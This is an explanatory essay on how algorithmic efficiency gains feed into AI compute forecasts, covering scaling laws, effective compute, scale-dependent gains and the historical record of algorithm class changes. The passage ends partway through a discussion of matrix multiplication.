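# Algorithmic progress and the compute AI needs: constant-factor speedups and fundamental breakthroughs

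## What are compute-efficiency gains, and why do AI forecasts depend on them?

A compute-efficiency gain is a reduction in the arithmetic a computer must do to reach a fixed result. If a new way of training an AI model reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the arithmetic, the gain is tenfold. Computer scientists have made such gains for decades in sorting, chess programs and machine learning. Many AI forecasts estimate when a capability will arrive by working out how much computation it will take and when developers will be able to afford it. Better algorithms bring that date forward, by an amount that depends on the type of improvement.

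### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Language models train on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for running the model and 4 for working out how to adjust it. Training a model of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,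 2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly a million times as much.

Research on efficiency often refers to three model designs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, with learned gates that control what enters the memory and what fades from it. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the tokens of a passage against one another, and it processes all of them at once during training. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and a small router that typically sends each token to only a few of them, so most of the parameters require no computation for any given token.

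The Transformer's parallelism matters because graphics processors get their speed from doing many calculations at the same time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network cannot take full advantage of these chips if it must finish one token before starting the next. A FLOP count misses this benefit because parallelism increases the number of FLOP a chip delivers per hour without changing how many the model needs.

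Researchers mostly use one of two measures to judge whether two models reach "the same result". The first is loss, the error score that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, and at one in five the loss is 1.6. The other measure is a benchmark, a fixed test such as a set of exam questions. Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model, but they become less useful as scores approach the top, because there is little room left to separate a better model from a worse one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that scores on one widely used test of academic knowledge rose from about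 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the expert level of roughly 90%.

Loss has the further attraction of falling in a regular way as compute grows. This regularity is a scaling law, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, writes the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version with no floor over eight orders of magnitude of compute and found α to be about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and on that curve halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

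The same arithmetic in reverse makes algorithms look very valuable. If a new training method lowers the loss by 5% at the same compute, the old method would need (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8 times as much compute, to match it. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the shape of a Transformer hardly matters, citing a shallow, wide network whose loss came within 3% of a deep, narrow one's. But on their own curve, a 3% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute.

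A measured gain therefore depends heavily on the curve used for the conversion, and that curve is less certain than it looks. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all are close to 0.05 when researchers leave out the floor. In one fit it reports, including the floor raises the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and matches the data much better. Scaling laws predict well over some ranges. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But scaling laws are curves fitted to observations, and different experiments can give different slopes.

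### From dollars to effective compute

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses two functions to describe how a developer's spending becomes AI performance. The first turns dollars into FLOP and reflects how good the hardware is for its price. The second turns FLOP into performance and reflects how good the algorithms are. Both improve over time, so the same budget buys more performance each year.

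Forecasters usually express algorithmic progress as a single multiplier. They multiply training compute by the efficiency gained since a base year to get effective compute, which is the compute that the base year's algorithms would need to achieve the same result. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the example that if the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, effective compute doubles every year even if physical compute stays the same. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early attempt to measure this growth, estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 25, and growth in physical compute, from better chips and bigger budgets, contributed a factor of 300,000.

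The last input to these forecasts is a compute anchor, an estimate of how much compute the capability in question will require. A 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines all the inputs. It multiplies the dollars spent on the largest training run by the FLOP each dollar buys. With the model's starting values of $61 million and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the result is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then multiplies this by the algorithmic gain and checks whether the product exceeds the anchor. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The forecast probability for a given year is the share of trials that exceed the anchor by that year.

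For example, suppose the anchor is 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, and today's largest run costs $100 million at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap is a factor of 10,000. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives annual growth factors of 2.5 for investment, 1.5 for FLOP per dollar and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10.

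| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Physical FLOP | Algorithmic gain | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | $250 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | $625 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 9 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 3 | $1.6 billion | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 27 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 4 | $3.9 billion | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 81 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |

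Effective compute passes the anchor of 10³⁰ operations in year 4. The actual run is about a fiftieth of that size, and better algorithms make up the difference. Without algorithmic progress, growth in spending and hardware would not reach the anchor until year 7. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the top of that range, effective compute passes the anchor in year 2.

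### Where the anchor comes from

The growth rates are based on data, but the anchor is much less certain because nobody has built the AI whose compute needs it estimates. One approach is to reason from the brain, as Ajeya Cotra did in her 2020 biological anchors forecast. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, her central estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, depending on which biological process she used for comparison.

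Epoch AI's own 2023 model instead extends a scaling law. As a language model's loss falls, its text becomes harder to tell from a human expert's, and a judge needs to read more of it to be sure. Epoch AI estimates the loss at which the judge would need to read roughly as much text as a scientific paper contains, then uses the scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach that loss.

Both approaches estimate how much compute a capability would need if it were built in a particular way. Cotra asked how much training would take with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. Epoch AI calls its figure a soft upper bound because someone may find a more efficient route to high-quality reasoning than training large models to imitate people. It thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, but this assumes that deep-learning models that generate text token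 by token remain the dominant approach.

### Three kinds of gain

Sorting a list of names illustrates the first two kinds of gain. A simple method compares every name with every other, which takes roughly n² steps for n names. For a million names that is 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes on a machine that does a billion steps a second. If a programmer tunes the code to run ten times as fast, the sort takes 100 seconds. This is a constant-factor gain, because the code runs ten times as fast however long the list is.

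Another programmer leaves the code untuned and switches to merge sort, which sorts small pieces of the list and then merges them. It takes roughly n × log₂(n) steps, about 20 million for the same list, and finishes in a fiftieth of a second, a 50,000-fold gain. The gain would be only 100-fold with a thousand names and about threefold with ten, so for a very short list the tuned code is faster. Switching to merge sort changes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so the gain depends on that size.

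The remaining kind, a change of method, replaces the approach so completely that the old estimate of the compute needed no longer applies. If the programmer wanted the sorted list only to find which name comes first alphabetically, one pass through the unsorted names is enough, and even a careful estimate of the sorting time is irrelevant.

People often call a constant-factor gain a "linear" speedup, meaning that it divides the compute needed by a fixed number. This is different from linear running time, in which the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the input. Merge sort's running time is close to linear, for example, but its advantage over the simple method grows with the size of the input.

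In AI, training compute plays the role that list size plays in sorting. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a constant-factor gain shifts the whole curve sideways, as Epoch AI explains in its newsletter. Some innovations also make the curve steeper, so developers with more compute gain more. A single multiplier for algorithmic progress describes a sideways shift exactly, but when the curve gets steeper, the multiplier depends on the scale at which it is measured. The comparison with sorting is limited, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, because computer scientists derive a sorting method's growth rate from the method itself, on any hardware, while a scaling law summarises experimental results.

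### What each kind does to a forecast

Constant-factor gains are easy to include in the calculation. At the growth rates in the table, a one-off tenfold gain brings the crossing forward by about a year, whatever the size of the anchor. If such gains keep arriving at a steady pace, forecasters can extend the trend as they do for chip prices. Efficiency gains also matter for rules that apply above a fixed number of training FLOP, and *The Closing Window* notes that the threshold has to come down as efficiency rises. Gains that grow with compute are harder to forecast, because forecasters have to assume that a pattern measured on small models continues at sizes nobody has yet trained.

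A new method can reduce the compute required. Suppose that in year 1 of the example somebody finds a way to get the same capability with 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers could already afford that in year 0, so the growth rates in the table no longer matter. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. In 2020, Cotra distinguished "relatively incremental and steady progress" from the chance of a breakthrough that makes an impossibly expensive model feasible, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

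Developers can always keep using the old method, so a breakthrough can lower the compute requirement but cannot raise it. If the anchor was right for the old method, a forecast that leaves out breakthroughs will therefore give a date that is too late, or the correct date if no breakthrough comes.

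## How can a constant-factor gain be told apart from a change in how cost grows?

Suppose researchers find that a new training method matches an old one with a tenth of the compute. Before using that result, a forecaster needs to know whether the factor would still be ten on a run a million times as large. That requires finding how the gain changes with compute.

### The gain as a function of compute

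*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) originally defined the compute-equivalent gain as a single ratio. It was meant for comparing techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. The researchers take a model trained with compute C, add the technique and record the new score. They then estimate C′, the compute the model would have needed to reach that score without the technique. The gain is C′/C.

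*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the ratio as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C). If f(C) is 10 at 10²⁰ FLOP, for example, the new algorithm needs only 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Scaling laws give this function a definite form. Call the part of the loss above the floor the reducible loss. Let it be a × C^(−α) for the old algorithm and b × C^(−β) for the new one. Both have the same floor, because the floor comes from the unpredictability of the text and not from the model. The algorithms match when

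a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β)

Solving for the new algorithm's compute gives C/f = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β). Dividing C by that gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. For example, if both exponents are 0.08, a new algorithm that lowers the reducible loss by 17% has a constant gain of 10. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, it grows as C^0.2, so it rises tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute.

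On a plot with logarithmic scales for both compute and reducible loss, each algorithm is a straight line, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the logarithm of the gain. Equal exponents give parallel lines. A larger exponent makes the new line steeper, so the two cross, at

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

The new algorithm is worse than the old one below C*. Above C*, it is better, and the gap between the lines widens as compute grows. If b is twice a, and the exponents are 0.08 and 0.10, the lines cross at 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The table compares this new algorithm with one that has a constant gain of 10.

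| Compute used by the old algorithm (FLOP) | Gain, parallel line | Gain, steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 10 | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 10 | 100 |
| 10³⁰ | 10 | 1,000 |

A gain of 0.1 means that the new algorithm needs ten times as much compute as the old one.

When the gain varies with scale, its growth rate also depends on which algorithm's compute is on the axis. Davidson and colleagues' ratio starts from the new algorithm's compute, and Gundlach and colleagues' function starts from the old one's. For the steeper line in the table, the gain rises tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in the new algorithm's compute or, equivalently, every 100,000-fold increase in the old one's.

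A forecaster who knows the exponents can still use effective compute. On the steeper line, C FLOP with the new algorithm is equivalent to an amount proportional to C^1.25 with the old one, so ten times the physical compute gives about 18 times the effective compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models algorithmic progress as a constant multiplier, likewise notes that changing the exponent in its equations is equivalent to multiplying an existing growth rate by some factor.

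Some gains depend on scale without following a power law. Gundlach and colleagues derive one such gain from a change in how developers split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into parameters, whereas the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both at about the same rate. If the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct, switching to the newer rule gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.1 at 10¹⁸, 2.6 again at about 4 × 10²¹ and 7 at 10²³. A researcher who tested only at the two scales where the gain is 2.6 would wrongly conclude that it was constant.

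Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrast the conventional model of capability with an extreme alternative. The conventional model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative sets it equal to min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 100, each model gives a capability of 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 increases capability to 100,000 in the conventional model, but in the alternative it stays at 10,000 until compute increases.

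### Growth rates and leading constants

A programmer can count the steps in a textbook algorithm, so there is no need to fit a curve. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that puts n filenames into alphabetical order in 0.5 × (n² + n) steps, which is 500,500 steps for 1,000 names. Big-O notation keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops its multiplier, so this algorithm is O(n²). The dropped multiplier, here 0.5, is called the leading constant. Formally, an algorithm is O(n²) if, for some fixed number K, it never takes more than K × n² steps once n is large enough.

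Doubling the list therefore roughly quadruples the work of an O(n²) sort, however well tuned the code is. For an O(n log n) sort such as merge sort, doubling a list of a million names multiplies the work by only 2.1. The next table extends the earlier comparison of these two sorts to more sizes and adds a case where the n log n sort's leading constant is 100 times as large. The sizes are powers of two, so their logarithms are whole numbers.

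| n | n² | n log₂ n | Gain, equal constants | Gain, constant 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 64 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 10,240 | 102 | 1.02 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 52,000 | 520 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 36 million | 360,000 |

With equal constants, the gain is n/log₂ n, which grows with n. Sherry and Thompson report the same pattern for nearest-neighbour search, which means finding the stored item closest to a given one. The improvement is 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million.

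The larger constant delays the benefit without removing it. In the last column the n log n algorithm loses badly at 16 items, draws level at about 1,000 and wins by a wide margin after that. The size at which two algorithms cost the same is their crossover point. For algorithms that take c × n^p and d × n^q steps, with q smaller than p, it is

n* = (d/c)^(1/(p − q))

When two algorithms' exponents differ only slightly, the input size above which the one with the smaller exponent needs fewer operations depends heavily on their constant factors. Going from n^2.9 to n^2.8 changes how the number of operations grows, but if the constant factor doubles, the new algorithm needs fewer operations only above n = 1,024. If the constant rises tenfold, that threshold is ten billion. Matrix multiplication is the standard example. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd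 algorithm or its successors, because these algorithms have such large constants, although such cases are exceptions among the algorithms they could check.

The crossover formula has the same form as the one for C*, so the same sensitivity applies to training. With exponents of 0.08 for the old algorithm and 0.10 for the new one, the new algorithm overtakes the old at 10¹⁵ FLOP if its coefficient b is twice a, a scale that hobbyists can afford. If b is four times a, the crossing moves to about 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times beyond the largest known runs, so nobody could yet benefit from the new algorithm and every affordable experiment would show it doing worse.

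### What measurements can and cannot separate

Both algorithms in the first table have a gain of 10 at 10²⁰ FLOP, so no experiment at that scale can tell them apart, however precise it is. At 10³⁰ FLOP, their gains differ by a factor of 100. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, one test would be enough only if researchers already knew that the gain was constant.

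Combining single tests from different studies can give a misleading picture of how a gain changes with scale. Forethought cites two papers on mixture-of-experts models, one estimating a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and the other a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP. Within each paper the gain grows with scale, but the papers disagree about its size and exponent, and comparing only these two estimates would suggest that it shrinks.

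Researchers therefore have to train both algorithms at several scales under the same conditions, then compare the slopes after subtracting the floor, since a curve that includes it bends as compute grows. The difference in slope is small. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, a tenfold rise in compute changes the ratio between the two reducible losses by less than 5%. A learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) that suits one model size but not another could easily hide or create a difference that small. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design across a range of sizes before concluding that Transformers have a steeper slope (an exponent of 0.093) than LSTMs (0.067).

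Extrapolation then magnifies any remaining error. Suppose researchers measure the gain correctly at 10¹⁷ FLOP and want to predict it at 10²⁵. The gain grows 40-fold over that range if β is 0.10, but 18-fold if β is 0.095 and 80-fold if it is 0.105. A 5% error in the exponent therefore changes the prediction by about a factor of two in either direction. The lines also may not stay straight for eight orders of magnitude.

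Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study finding that filtering out poor training data helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is best not to filter. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can therefore lead researchers to adopt ideas whose gains fade with scale, or to reject ideas that would have helped at larger scale.

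Analyzing models that other people have already trained costs less than running new experiments, but it separates the two kinds of gain poorly. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of a scaling law to about 230 published language-model results. Their preferred version treats progress as a steady multiplier on parameters and data. They also tried three versions that handle the scaling exponents differently, some by letting them change over time. On data held back from the fitting, the preferred version explained about 91% of the variation and the alternatives 88% to 91%. The constant-factor version fit best, but by too little to rule out changing exponents.

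The two are hard to tell apart partly because newer models also tend to be bigger. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute behind notable models. If developers adopted the steeper algorithm from the first table and then discovered nothing more, its gain over the old one would still rise by about 42% a year because they kept scaling up. In yearly results, that looks like a steady stream of inventions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, has the same difficulty. It assumes that progress shifts the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope. Its appendix considers a change of slope, but there were too few frontier models at widely different scales to test the idea.

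### When there is no multiplier

Calculating the ratio C′/C requires knowing C′, the compute the old method would need to match the new result. Davidson and colleagues often had only a lower bound for C′. For example, Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks even though GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those benchmarks is therefore more than 20-fold, but the comparison does not show how much more.

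If the old method's loss levels off above the loss the new method reaches, C′ does not exist. Suppose the old method's loss approaches a plateau above the floor, and the remaining distance shrinks as C^(−0.1). Halving that distance takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 1,000, and no budget ever reaches the plateau. The gain is finite for losses the old method can reach, grows without limit as the target loss approaches the plateau, and is undefined at the plateau and below it. Gundlach and colleagues note in their formal definition that the function may be undefined at some levels of performance.

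Going from exponential to polynomial cost has nearly the same effect in practice. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take 40 trillion years on a machine doing a billion steps a second. One that takes n³ steps would finish in a thousandth of a second on the same machine. The ratio is finite, about 10²⁴, but Sherry and Thompson point out that no improvement in hardware could have made the same difference. The ratio also grows with n, reaching about 10⁵³ at n = 200, so no single multiplier describes the gain at every problem size.

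A multiplier can also stop applying at the largest scale. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, reduces the compute needed to match the larger model. But Epoch AI notes that if the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not let developers spend another 10²⁵ FLOP to get a better one. The usual definition of effective compute would wrongly imply that it does.

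### Does every change of method reduce to an efficiency gain?

One way to express any improvement as an efficiency gain is to estimate the compute the old method would have needed for the same result and divide it by the compute the new method used. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, objects to doing this for some changes to language models, which he calls "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". His examples are training on human feedback, long reasoning before answering, and the ability to handle images as well as text. He describes paradigm shifts as attempts to do something different rather than to do the same thing more efficiently.

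A commenter on the post replied that several of these changes do have a multiplier, because a much smaller model with them can match a larger model without them. The commenter is right about benchmarks where both kinds of model can score. Davidson and colleagues calculated multipliers for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They found a gain of more than 3,900 times at following instructions, more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. These changes can therefore be described as efficiency gains on a particular task, but a forecast can't use a single multiplier for all tasks.

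The same commenter adds that newer training methods let models do advanced mathematics and programming that were far beyond older models. Nobody has measured how much compute the old methods would need for those tasks, and possibly no amount would be enough, so any multiplier relies on extrapolation. If forecasters had expected a capability to take 10³⁰ FLOP and a new method achieves it with 10²², the apparent 100-million-fold gain could come from a much more efficient method, an estimate that was far too high, or both.

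A dialogue in Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, contains a weaker form of the redescription. A character representing forecasters suggests treating a compute estimate as a soft upper bound, since paradigm shifts will predictably lead to faster methods. The character is right about the direction of the error, but predicting a date also requires estimating how large the error is.

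Describing a breakthrough as an average rate of progress also hides when it happened. Suppose researchers make no progress for 39 years, then find a method that needs 10¹⁵ times less compute. Averaged over 40 years, the gain is 2.4-fold a year, which is close to many estimates of steady algorithmic progress. A forecaster who extended that average would have predicted a gain of about 6,000-fold in the first decade, when there was none, and would have had no warning of the jump.

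## How often have textbook algorithms improved by a class change?

Using merge sort instead of comparing every pair of names is a class change, an improvement in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson compiled the histories of 113 algorithm families to find out how often computer scientists make such improvements. A family is a group of algorithms that solve the same problem. The family for sorting by comparison has 18 members, including merge sort.

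Earlier claims about algorithmic progress rested on a few cases. In 2010, scientists advising the US President wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from processors in many areas, but they had data only for linear solvers. For a broader sample, Sherry and Thompson took 11 fields of computer science from the syllabuses of 20 leading universities and chose one textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s. That gave 57 textbooks, because some fields are too young to have early ones. They included a problem if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it. They drew the history of each problem's algorithms from more than 1,100 papers in total.

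An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case number of steps. Even a drop from n^2.9 to n^2.8 counted, but a constant-factor gain did not. The families have about eight algorithms each, most of which did not qualify. First algorithms and improvements together total 276. Subtracting one first algorithm per family leaves 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family.

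### How large the gains were

Sherry and Thompson measured each family's total gain at three problem sizes and converted it into a compound yearly rate, counting only the years from 1940 on. They compared these rates with the growth of processor speed on a standard benchmark between 1978 and 2017. The last column of the table shows the median rate compounded over 40 years.

| Problem size | Families that beat hardware | Median yearly gain | Median gain over 40 years |
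|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 10-fold |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 270-fold |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 19,000-fold |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items or more. But most families are far from the median, near one of two extremes. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for problems with a billion items. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because researchers replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one.

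The yearly rates for this top group are not very meaningful, because a single discovery can account for them. At n = 1,000, one switch from 2ⁿ steps to n³ averages out to a speedup of more than 4,000-fold a year over 80 years. The share of families in the group is more informative. About 31% of all families started with an exponential algorithm or worse. If every family in the top group started there, a little under half of the apparently hopeless problems eventually became manageable.

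### How often a family changes class

Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families already known. The share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical best, that the easy discoveries had been made, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods.

They also estimated the chance that a family moves from one growth class to another in a given year. For each year, they divided the number of families that made the move by the number that could have made it, then averaged the results over 1940 to 2019. The chance was 1.55% a year for moving from n³ to n² and 0.5% for moving from n² to n. At constant rates, it would take about 65 years on average for a cubic family to get a quadratic algorithm, and 200 years for a quadratic family to get a linear one. These times are rough, since the rates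 were not constant and a quadratic family can also move to n log n, which is nearly as good as linear. The calculation also rounds growth rates up to the next class, so an improvement from n³ to n^2.7 does not count as a move.

The timing of class changes can be irregular, as the history of optimal binary search trees shows. A binary search tree stores items so that each comparison in a lookup sends the search left or right. The optimal tree has the shortest average search, given how often people look up each item. Nobody could check every possible tree for 1,000 items, because there are about 10⁵⁹⁷ of them. In Sherry and Thompson's account, Donald Knuth found a cubic method in 1971, which builds the answer up from solutions to smaller problems and takes about a billion steps for 1,000 items. Hu and Tucker found an n log n method in the same year, which takes about 10,000 steps. These were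 two class changes in one year, and no exact method in the following half century had a better growth rate.

### What the count leaves out

Several of the study's rules make progress look smaller than it was for users. The study leaves out constant-factor gains, memory savings, and the speedup from spreading work over many processors. It also rates each algorithm by its worst case. Quicksort takes about n log n steps on most lists but n² on a few, so the study counts it as an n² algorithm.

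Sherry and Thompson also gave no credit for replacing one exponential algorithm with another, reasoning that the problem goes from "too large to do" to "too large to do." That is reasonable for the problem sizes they used, but less so for small ones. At n = 30, cutting the number of steps from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ reduces the running time from 37 years to about a second on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

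The choice of textbooks probably has the opposite effect. Problems often get into textbooks because somebody found a clever way to solve them, so a random sample of computing problems might show fewer class changes. The results do not depend much on which families the study included. An earlier version, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, had 128 families and found that 13% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The shares that beat hardware were 17%, 30% and 45%, and the chance of moving from n² to n was 0.41% a year. But both versions drew on the same kind of textbook list, so their agreement is not evidence about problems that textbooks leave out.

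A much larger leading constant could offset a new algorithm's better growth rate, but at a million items the gain was nearly identical with and without constants. Only 11% of the papers reported a full count of steps, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the counts from published descriptions where they could. Counting sort, for example, is O(n) but has four loops over the data, which makes 4n steps. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constant fell by 28% on average.

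This is good evidence for the algorithms Sherry and Thompson could check. The evidence is weaker for the remaining 35% because, as they acknowledge, complicated algorithms may be both harder to count and more likely to have large constants.

### Approximate algorithms

The study also required exact answers, which many users don't need. A delivery company may be happy with a route 1% longer than the shortest one if it can find that route in a minute. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when some error is allowed, using a slightly larger set of 118 problems and 332 approximate algorithms.

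They found that approximation significantly improved the growth rate for about a fifth of the problems. When they calculated speedups at particular sizes and error tolerances, 85% to 90% of problems showed no noticeable gain over the best exact algorithm. Fewer problems benefited by this second measure because some of the better growth rates are only slightly better. Most of the problems that did speed up had enormous gains, and very few had moderate ones.

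The largest gains came from NP-hard problems, which have no known exact polynomial algorithm and, most researchers suspect, no possible one. Between a quarter and a third of those in the collection have an approximate polynomial algorithm. The best-known is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, even with analysis specific to that case. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Approximation also raised the share of problems with a linear-time algorithm from 35% to 43%, which matters most for very large datasets.

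Among problems with a usable approximate algorithm, 75% have one whose error users can make as small as they want by running it longer. But about 15% of the algorithms can be wrong by more than 10, or by more than a factor of 10, on large problems.

Improvements in exact algorithms have become less common since the 1970s, but approximate algorithms show no such decline. They have brought improvements on 8% to 12% of the problems in each decade since then. Counting only exact algorithms therefore makes recent progress look slower than it was.

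Deep learning also produces approximate answers. Li and colleagues argue that if few textbook problems have approximations with guaranteed accuracy, the functions that AI models learn will often lack such guarantees too. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence about how useful those functions are. Of the 118 problems, 60 have no approximate algorithms at all, partly because many are yes-or-no questions with no natural measure of error and partly because few people have tried to find any. A method can also work well in practice without anyone being able to prove how well.

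### When no further class change is possible

Some algorithm families stop improving by a class change because their best known algorithm already has the same growth rate as a lower bound. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a certain kind needs at least a given number of steps. The only gains left for these families are in the leading constant.

Any method that sorts 1,000 names by comparing them needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. It must identify one order out of 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possibilities, and because each comparison has two outcomes, k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Merge sort takes roughly 10,000 steps, so no other comparison method can improve on it by more than about 17%. Counting sort avoids this limit because it tallies how often each value appears and never compares two items. It takes linear time when the items are whole numbers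 in a limited range.

According to a study by Liu that Li and colleagues cite, about half of textbook problems already have exact algorithms with the best possible growth rate. These problems can't improve by another class change, however fast they improved in the past. For example, Sherry and Thompson report that the running time for finding which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum fell from n³ to n² to n log n to n between 1977 and 1982. It can't fall to a lower class because any method has to read all n numbers.

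For many other problems, the best known algorithm takes far more steps than the lower bound researchers have proved. Until November 2026, matrix multiplication was the most famous of these problems. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n × n matrices is a sum of n products, and there are n² entries, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He had reportedly set out to prove that eight were necessary (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The method also works on a large n × n matrix cut into four blocks, and then on the blocks themselves. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the total grows as about n^2.81. Over the following decades, researchers used more elaborate identities of this kind to lower the exponent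 to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the product has n² entries to write down, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

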